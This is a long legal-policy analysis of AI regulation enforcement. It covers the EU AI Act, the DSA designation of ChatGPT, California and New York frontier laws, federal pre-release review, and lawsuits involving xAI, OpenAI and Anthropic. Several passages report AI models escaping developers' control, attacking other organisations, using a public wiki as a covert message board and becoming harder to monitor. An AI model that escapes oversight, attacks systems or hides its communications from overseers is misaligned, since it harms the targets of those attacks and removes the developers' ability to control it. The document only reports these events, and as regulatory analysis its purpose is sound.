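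A developer might argue that the Commission skipped one of these steps or had too little evidence to take the next one. The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, but it can evaluate the model's compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can require measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

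Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving a false answer or no answer to a request for information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. Unlike the DSA, the article does not provide for daily penalties for continued non-compliance.

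The AI Act also expressly requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This gives the Commission clearer warning of the requirement than Luxembourg's regulator had in the Amazon case.

The route to court is the same as under the DSA. A developer has two months and ten days from receiving a binding decision to challenge it in the General Court. The deadline for challenging the AI Act directly has passed, but a developer can still challenge a provision of the Act when contesting a decision based on it, as Amazon did with the DSA.

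### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October, after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both developers had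 already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The Office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

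OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. As of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a finding of breach, a fine or a recall.

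So far the AI Office has fared better than Ofcom did with its February notices, which Meta, TikTok and X challenged in court. But OpenAI and Anthropic have only had to answer questions, and the Commission may struggle to check their answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. In an open letter described by Uuk, three campaign groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

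### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers incidents in which models escape from a testing environment. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment.

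The Act's text supports arguments both for and against covering models before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. This exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a model's escape would hardly fit that definition.

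If the model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the provider had Article 55 duties for it, and saying that the test was internal seems a weak defence. If the developer had not yet released the model, it could argue more convincingly that no regulated model existed.

The Act's incident reporting rule is similarly open to dispute, because it prohibits "undue delay" without defining it in days. A company accused of reporting late could contest both when the reporting period began and whether the incident was serious enough to require a report. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when it received the report. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

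### What ChatGPT's designation adds

The AI Act regulates OpenAI's models, while the DSA regulates the service that people use. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes ChatGPT as the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA. The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine because its search function had 159.1 million EU users.

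From January 2027, ChatGPT's search function will have the same duties as other designated search engines. Its risk assessment will have to cover topics including elections, public health and children. The requirement to keep an advertising archive will apply to a new part of the business, since OpenAI announced advertisements for European users only weeks before the designation, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out. Outside researchers will also gain access to some of ChatGPT's data, a right the AI Act doesn't give them. The maximum fine is double the AI Act's.

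OpenAI could dispute how far these duties extend. Most ChatGPT conversations do not involve a web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment. That is plausible, since the same model writes answers with and without a web search, but a designation based on search users would then cover a much larger product.

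An introductory passage in the AI Act is meant to limit duplication. If a company manages a model's risks under the DSA, the Commission should presume that the company has met the matching AI Act duties, unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA does not cover. Cyberattacks by an escaped agent are probably one such risk.

The list of designation challenges that Peers updated on 18 October included none by OpenAI. If OpenAI received the decision on 31 August, its deadline to sue was around 10 November. Like Amazon, it would have struggled to dispute its own user count.

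### California and New York

Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a law firm's midyear review, explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with at least 10^26 operations. California also puts a few lighter duties on smaller companies that train such models.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
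|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
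| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Alston & Bird gives 19 March 2026 as the RAISE Act's start date, which matches the text the governor signed in December 2025. Later amendments moved the date to January 2027 and brought the law much closer to California's. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million.

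Neither law now specifies how safe a model must be. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by the model. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish or follow its framework, or that misleads the public about the risks. Every three months, the company must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

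The penalties are small compared with the EU's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour.

California's definition of an incident is also quite narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might therefore fall outside the definition, although the EU's Code treats serious cyberattacks as incidents.

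The most obvious argument against both state laws is that they compel speech. An AI developer could argue that a framework forces it to give an opinion on which catastrophes are likely, much as California's design code made companies give opinions on harmful content. California could reply that the developer is describing its own product and safety practices, and that the state does not tell it what to conclude. That reply seems stronger for test results and descriptions of procedures than for predictions about catastrophic risk.

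A trade secrets challenge would be weaker, because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Incident reports are easier to defend than public risk assessments, because they go to the state confidentially and are mostly factual. A company might have a better chance of challenging vague parts of the definition of an incident, such as what counts as "materially increased" risk.

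Other states are adding to these duties. An Illinois bill would also require an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. The order exempted laws on child safety, data centre construction and governments' own purchases of AI, but those exemptions would not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

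An executive order can't repeal a state law. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, or persuade Congress to override it. ABC News reports that by mid-June the White House had given no sign that it would itself sue a state over an AI law. The Justice Department has, however, intervened in a company's lawsuit over Colorado's AI law.

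Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senior members of both parties criticised it sharply. No such override appears to have become law.

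A federal statute along those lines would still require developers to disclose, but to the federal government instead. Developers could raise the same compelled speech arguments against that requirement.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security risks of advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

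Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. The episode lasted 19 days, less time than the High Court took to write its judgment on Ofcom's information notices.

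OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and received approval for a general launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic can't treat the framework as voluntary. The timing supports that view, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

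The framework remains secret. Conner (2026), an official of the same think tank, points out in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that the public does not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may also share them with foreign governments. A watchdog group has sued for information about the framework, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

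Compulsory licensing would be open to challenge because no statute clearly provides for it. An article in Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly stop any permit system that lacked a plausible legal basis. If a developer agrees to a request, though, a court has little to review. Congress has, however, authorised export controls by statute. That statute also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual form of court review for federal agencies, so a developer would mostly have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

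The constitutional argument is unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. When a government licenses speech, these protections typically include clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a court, none of which a secret framework offers. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of models whose weights anyone can download.

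### Duties, sanctions and grounds of attack

The last column gives the argument that best fits the wording of each rule and the cases on older laws. In the American rows, which court would hear a challenge depends partly on who sues first.

| Duty or measure | Enforcer | Sanction | Reviewing court | Most likely ground of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: accept systemic-risk status above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Heavier duties; fine for not meeting them | General Court, then Court of Justice | This model poses no systemic risk |
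| AI Act: assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall | General Court, then Court of Justice | The exemption for research and testing |
| AI Act: report serious incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | General Court, then Court of Justice | The event was not serious, or the delay not undue |
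| AI Act: answer questions and give access to models | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | General Court, then Court of Justice | The demand is broader than necessary |
| DSA: ChatGPT's duties as a search engine | European Commission | Up to 6% of turnover | General Court, then Court of Justice | The duties do not extend to the chat function |
| SB 53: publish a framework and model reports | California attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | State courts, or federal courts up to the Ninth Circuit | Compelled speech |
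| SB 53: report incidents | California attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | State courts, or federal courts up to the Ninth Circuit | Vague definitions |
| RAISE Act: publish a framework and report incidents | New York attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State courts, or federal courts up to the Second Circuit | Compelled speech |
| Federal testing before release | None; formally voluntary | None in the order | Federal courts, if the government makes it compulsory | No statute authorises it |
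| Export controls on a model | US Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties | Federal courts, with limited review | Commerce exceeded its powers, or restricted speech |

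## What have the first lawsuits against AI rules shown?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged three state AI laws, and no court has yet made a final ruling on whether any of them is valid. Judges refused to block California's law on training data and Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. Colorado agreed not to enforce its law on AI discrimination while legislators considered replacing it.

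Two other developers have sued over authorities' decisions under older laws. OpenAI got a €15 million data protection fine overturned in Italy. Anthropic won one case and lost another after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

| Case | Filed | Main result | Did the measure apply in the meantime? | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI against California | 29 December 2025 | Injunction refused after 65 days | Yes | Appeal argued, 18 November 2026 |
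| xAI against Colorado | 9 April 2026 | Agreed pause in enforcement | No | Lawsuit put on hold, 27 April 2026; legislators then revised the law |
| xAI against Minnesota | 27 July 2026 | Injunction refused after 39 days | Yes | Notice of appeal, 4 September 2026 |
| OpenAI against Italy's regulator | Early 2025 | Fine annulled after about 13 months | No, from March 2025 | Judgment, 18 March 2026 |
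| Anthropic in California | 9 March 2026 | Anthropic won after 171 days | No, from 26 March 2026 | Judgment, 27 August 2026 |
| Anthropic in Washington | 9 March 2026 | Anthropic lost after 200 days | Yes | Request for a rehearing, 13 October 2026 |

### Grok's training data

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. An illustrator could learn which image collections a developer used, but not whether those collections included a particular drawing.

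xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment, denied it due process and took its property without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models.

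The property argument can succeed against a disclosure law. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. In 2002 a federal appeals court relied on that principle to stop Massachusetts from making tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand.

Judge Jesus Bernal nevertheless refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough. The judge needed to know what xAI would have to reveal that competitors didn't already know, since a training data summary that mentions public web pages would tell them very little.

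American courts can keep evidence under seal, so a company that has to describe a secret in order to protect it need not make it public. A developer that had bought an unusual set of engineering drawings, for example, could privately name the seller to the judge and explain how the published summary would lead competitors to the same source. Meta, TikTok and X lost their proportionality argument against Ofcom's information notices for a similar lack of detail.

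The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, so he applied intermediate scrutiny to the compelled speech claim. *AI meets the gavel*, a review by the law firm White & Case, adds that he considered it permissible to require purely factual and uncontroversial information that is reasonably related to a substantial government interest. This was more favourable to California than the strict scrutiny the Ninth Circuit applied to hate speech reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The difference makes sense, because a developer can say where its data came from without giving an opinion on a contested subject.

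White & Case also describes a New York case in which a federal judge dismissed a challenge to an algorithmic pricing law, which requires businesses to tell customers when they use personal data to set prices. The firm sees "an emerging judicial consensus" that courts will treat AI disclosure duties as commercial speech. Two trial court rulings are weak evidence of a consensus, particularly since neither binds other judges.

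xAI also came closer to winning than the result suggests. Judge Bernal wrote that it had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A preliminary injunction requires more than a possibility. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) makes the related point that the judge did not find the law constitutional. He decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for early relief.

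Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California told the court that transparency about training data served "an important governmental interest". xAI has some reason for hope, because the Ninth Circuit reversed a similar refusal in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. But the law has applied for eleven months, so a victory would come too late to protect what xAI has already published.

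### Colorado pauses a law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and healthcare. It requires developers and the businesses that use these systems to assess their impact, disclose information about them and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The assessment requirement raises some of the same legal questions as frontier AI laws, although the Act is not aimed at catastrophic risk.

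xAI sued on 9 April 2026, almost 12 weeks before the Act's start date of 30 June. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists four constitutional grounds, which were free speech, due process, equal protection and interference with interstate commerce. xAI's equal protection argument was that developers would have to take race and sex into account to avoid unequal results. In hiring, for instance, a developer might adjust a system to favour some applicants, which would put others at a disadvantage. xAI also objected that Colorado would in effect be regulating how companies develop AI in other states, according to Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ*.

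Two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) notes that the department filed its own complaint, based on equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the intervention as the Trump administration's first court action to limit state AI regulation. No judge has ruled on xAI's complaint or the department's.

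xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the law before it took effect. A magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April. Under the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the attorney general cannot start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that happen before the court rules on xAI's future request for an injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. xAI must file that request within 28 days after Colorado finishes the rules implementing the law.

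The pause is unusually generous to companies. The order does not limit it to xAI, and the state can never take enforcement action against companies for anything they do during it. If Colorado finished its rules in March 2027, xAI could wait until April to ask for an injunction. If the judge then refused it in July, the attorney general could act only on violations from August onwards, so the state would lose 13 months of enforcement from 30 June 2026 despite winning the ruling.

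The agreement also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. They produced a narrower version that focuses more on transparency and disclosure. Wharton described it as awaiting a decision from Governor Jared Polis.

A lawsuit can contribute to a change like this without a court ruling on whether the original law was valid. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so once legislators repeal a duty, a judge usually dismisses the claim against it as moot. The company can then amend its complaint to challenge the new version, as the Colorado order allows, or drop the case if it finds the changes acceptable. Since no court has decided whether the old duty was constitutional, another state could copy it and face the same arguments.

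Colorado's legislators might well have narrowed the Act without xAI's lawsuit, though the suit added pressure and gave them more time. Governor Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the Act in 2024, and he later convened a working group to revise it. A count of court rulings would miss the change, because the original duties could disappear even though Colorado has not lost a contested decision.

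### Eighty-one days in Minnesota

Minnesota enacted its ban on AI nudification technology on 7 May 2026, by a combined vote of 197 to 1. The law took effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for a temporary restraining order two days later. It argued that the ban restricted speech based on its content and covered too much lawful speech.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the order on 31 July, reasoning that waiting nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate" (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). He had asked the two sides to keep things as they were until a normal hearing, but they could not agree, so he set an early hearing for 19 August.

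On 4 September the judge refused a preliminary injunction as well, again largely because of the delay. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) that he also found the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". xAI had not disputed the state's interest in reducing such images. The office cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, in the 11 days after X introduced a new image editing feature.

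MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. This is unusual in a free speech case, where the strength of the constitutional argument often decides whether a court blocks the law. xAI appealed the same day, according to the *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* page on AI Challenge Watch, a lawyer's tracker of cases against state AI laws.

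Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises both the law and the judge's reasoning about delay. Companies often sue just before a law takes effect, and xAI faced a penalty of up to $500,000 each time someone used its tool unlawfully. At that rate, 1,000 images could cost it $500 million. The ban is not limited to images that people make of others without consent, and Techdirt thinks it could cover someone who edits a photograph of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one because it thought the bill went too far.

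xAI's delay in July was a good reason to refuse the restraining order, because it left the judge only two days to decide. It is a weaker reason to refuse an injunction for the rest of the case, because the judge had held a full hearing by September and the delay did not reduce the penalties xAI could face.

Suing early also has risks, as Wikimedia found when the High Court declined to rule on its human rights arguments. But a developer that knows a statute will cover it can fairly easily avoid xAI's mistake by filing soon after the governor signs the bill. The Minnesota judge cited an earlier case in which the court said a challenger could have sued on the day of enactment.

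### The wrong regulator in Rome

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, ten days after a data breach. It lifted the ban in April on conditions that included a public information campaign. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. Its reasons included that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the regulator, had not shown a legal basis for using personal data to train its models, and had no system to check users' ages. It also ordered the company to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media.

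OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. Filing the case had automatically suspended the order to run the campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole decision and released the guarantee.

OpenAI won on its first ground, that the Garante was the wrong authority. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had no EU base and therefore no lead authority under the GDPR, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's regulator formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case by then, but it did not issue the fine until more than eight months later.

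The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU base during a case. The judge therefore relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, under which an authority that has not yet made a final decision should transfer the case to the new lead authority. The opinion is not binding, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance.

The Garante had argued that only continuing violations moved to Ireland. It sent the Irish regulator its files on those and kept the violations it considered complete before February 2024. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The Board's opinion says that such cases "mainly" concern continuing violations, which does not exclude others. The judge also thought the Garante's approach put the questions in the wrong order, because a court would have to examine the nature of each violation before it knew whether the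 authority had the power to act.

The Garante's position had some merit. OpenAI allegedly failed to report the breach in March 2023, when no lead authority existed, and it is a little strange that a later change in the company's structure removed Italy's power to punish that failure. But the judge's rule is easier to apply, and it prevents two authorities from splitting one investigation, as the Garante had begun to do.

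The court did not examine the other nine grounds after deciding that point. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment is therefore not an approval of how OpenAI trained its models. The Garante can appeal further only to Italy's highest civil court, and only on points of law.

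The result was still a serious setback for enforcement. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind against generative AI in Europe. Almost three years after the Garante's emergency ban, no fine remained. The same dispute should not arise over the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, because the Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce them.

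### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute began with limits it had placed on the use of its Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February 2026.

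The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because the department had used two statutes that send challenges to different courts, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

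In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her within 17 days. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

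The officials' words made this difficult for the government. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the memorandum justifying the designation included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that Anthropic's refusal to change its contract would have created the same risk without any public statements. Judge Lin pointed out that the disputed limits had existed for two years, during which the department gave the company a top secret security clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

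She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the statute before her. The government had largely dropped its original concern that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, because the company had no such access. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using an emergency law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. But the judge stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

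The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other statute. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military technology during an active conflict, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that disliked the product could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

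On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised security work. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

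### How much should judges defer on national security?

The two results are partly compatible. In September the government told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions" under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The California case also covered much broader measures, including a ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. Judges have good reason to defer when a defence department chooses software for its own systems, but less when it tries to cut a company off from other customers.

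But the courts also differed in how they reviewed the government's stated fear that Anthropic might secretly change Claude before delivering it. Judge Lin compared that fear with what officials had said and done, and concluded that it was not the real reason. The majority in Washington asked whether the record supported the department's fear well enough, and found that it did.

This difference could decide other cases about advanced AI. Nobody can prove that a model will never behave unexpectedly, so a government can nearly always describe a plausible risk. Developers will therefore rarely win if judges ask only whether the government's fear was reasonable. If judges also ask whether the fear was genuine, a company can cite officials' emails, public statements and changes of position as evidence that it was not.

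Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* tries to reconcile the two approaches using two Supreme Court cases. In 2018 the Court upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several countries, deferring on national security despite his hostile remarks about Muslims. In 2019 it rejected the official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived. The title's distinction between expertise and pretext is sensible. Military officials know more than judges about the dangers of unreliable software, but that knowledge doesn't help them show that they acted for the reason they gave.

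In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to military needs. He thinks the department faces uncertainty if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its model. This is a strong reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker one for punishing the supplier's unrelated business.

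Courts are unlikely to defer this much to most AI regulators. A California official who enforces a duty to publish a safety framework, for example, makes no military judgement. The federal government could more easily claim such deference when defending emergency measures, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

### Three state laws and one company

There are very few relevant rulings. xAI's three lawsuits have produced two decisions on preliminary injunctions and one agreed pause. Only the California judge assessed the constitutional arguments, and he did so provisionally. None of the six cases tested a duty to publish a frontier safety framework, assess catastrophic risks or report a serious incident.

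The first rulings on AI laws are weak evidence that these laws are easier to defend than child safety laws. Trial courts blocked at least part of 14 of the 18 child safety laws that NetChoice challenged, and did not block the other four (22%). Judges left both California's and Minnesota's AI laws in force, which would happen only about 5% of the time if AI laws faced the same odds. But the Minnesota judge relied on xAI's delay, which has little to do with the law itself. Without that case, only the California ruling remains, and it would have had a 22% chance of happening even if AI laws were no easier to defend.

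The laws also differ in what they require. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose facts about a product, while many of the child safety laws restrict who can use a service or what users can see. Minnesota's ban is closer to those restrictions, so a ruling on its validity might have had the opposite outcome. One company brought all three lawsuits, so its choices of which laws to challenge and when have a large effect on the results.

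In OpenAI's case, as in the Meta and TikTok fee cases and Amazon's Luxembourg case, the authority lost because of how it had acted, and the company did not have to prove that its conduct was lawful. The Commission could set its fees again, and Luxembourg's regulator could reconsider Amazon's fine, but Italy's Garante can't correct its decision by following a better procedure. Unless a higher court disagrees with the Rome judge, Ireland's regulator would have to take up the case, more than three years after the breach.

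## How far does the online record predict what will happen to AI rules?

The online cases are a good guide to how the EU courts will treat the AI Act, because the same judges will apply similar tests to similar duties. They are a weaker guide to US courts, where judges disagree about how strictly to review disclosure laws. The cases probably exaggerate how often companies resist in both places, since most concern decisions that a company thought worth fighting.

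### Orders that nobody fights

Court results can overstate how often companies escape a regulator's orders. If a regulator issues 100 orders, companies might obey 90, challenge the ten that look weakest and win four. They would have won 40% of their lawsuits but escaped only 4% of the orders. Ofcom's dealings with American platforms may be similar, since 4chan's lawyer counts about 200 orders and only four refusals.

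The record can also make regulators look stronger than they are. A regulator may soften an order to avoid a lawsuit, and legislators may drop a duty before anyone can challenge it. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that California's SB 53 has no "kill switch" requirement and no rigid testing regime, unlike the AI safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024. If SB 53 holds up in court, one reason may be that legislators had already left out what developers most disliked.

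Any success rate also leaves out pending cases, which in April 2026 covered almost the whole value of Ireland's data protection fines. Depending on how the courts rule, the regulator could lose nearly all of those fines or end up with a nearly perfect record.

### What TikTok and AliExpress promised

A company under investigation under the DSA can offer commitments. If the European Commission accepts them, they become binding and settle the issues they cover without a fine. Three examples show how much enforcement a list of lawsuits would miss:

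| Case | Proceedings opened | Commitments accepted | Time taken | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 105 days | Permanent |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 15 months | Five years |
| TikTok advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | 5 December 2025 | 21 months | Five years |

TikTok Lite was a version of TikTok that rewarded people for activities such as watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU and not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal. The European Commission (2024) described the case as the first it had closed under the DSA.

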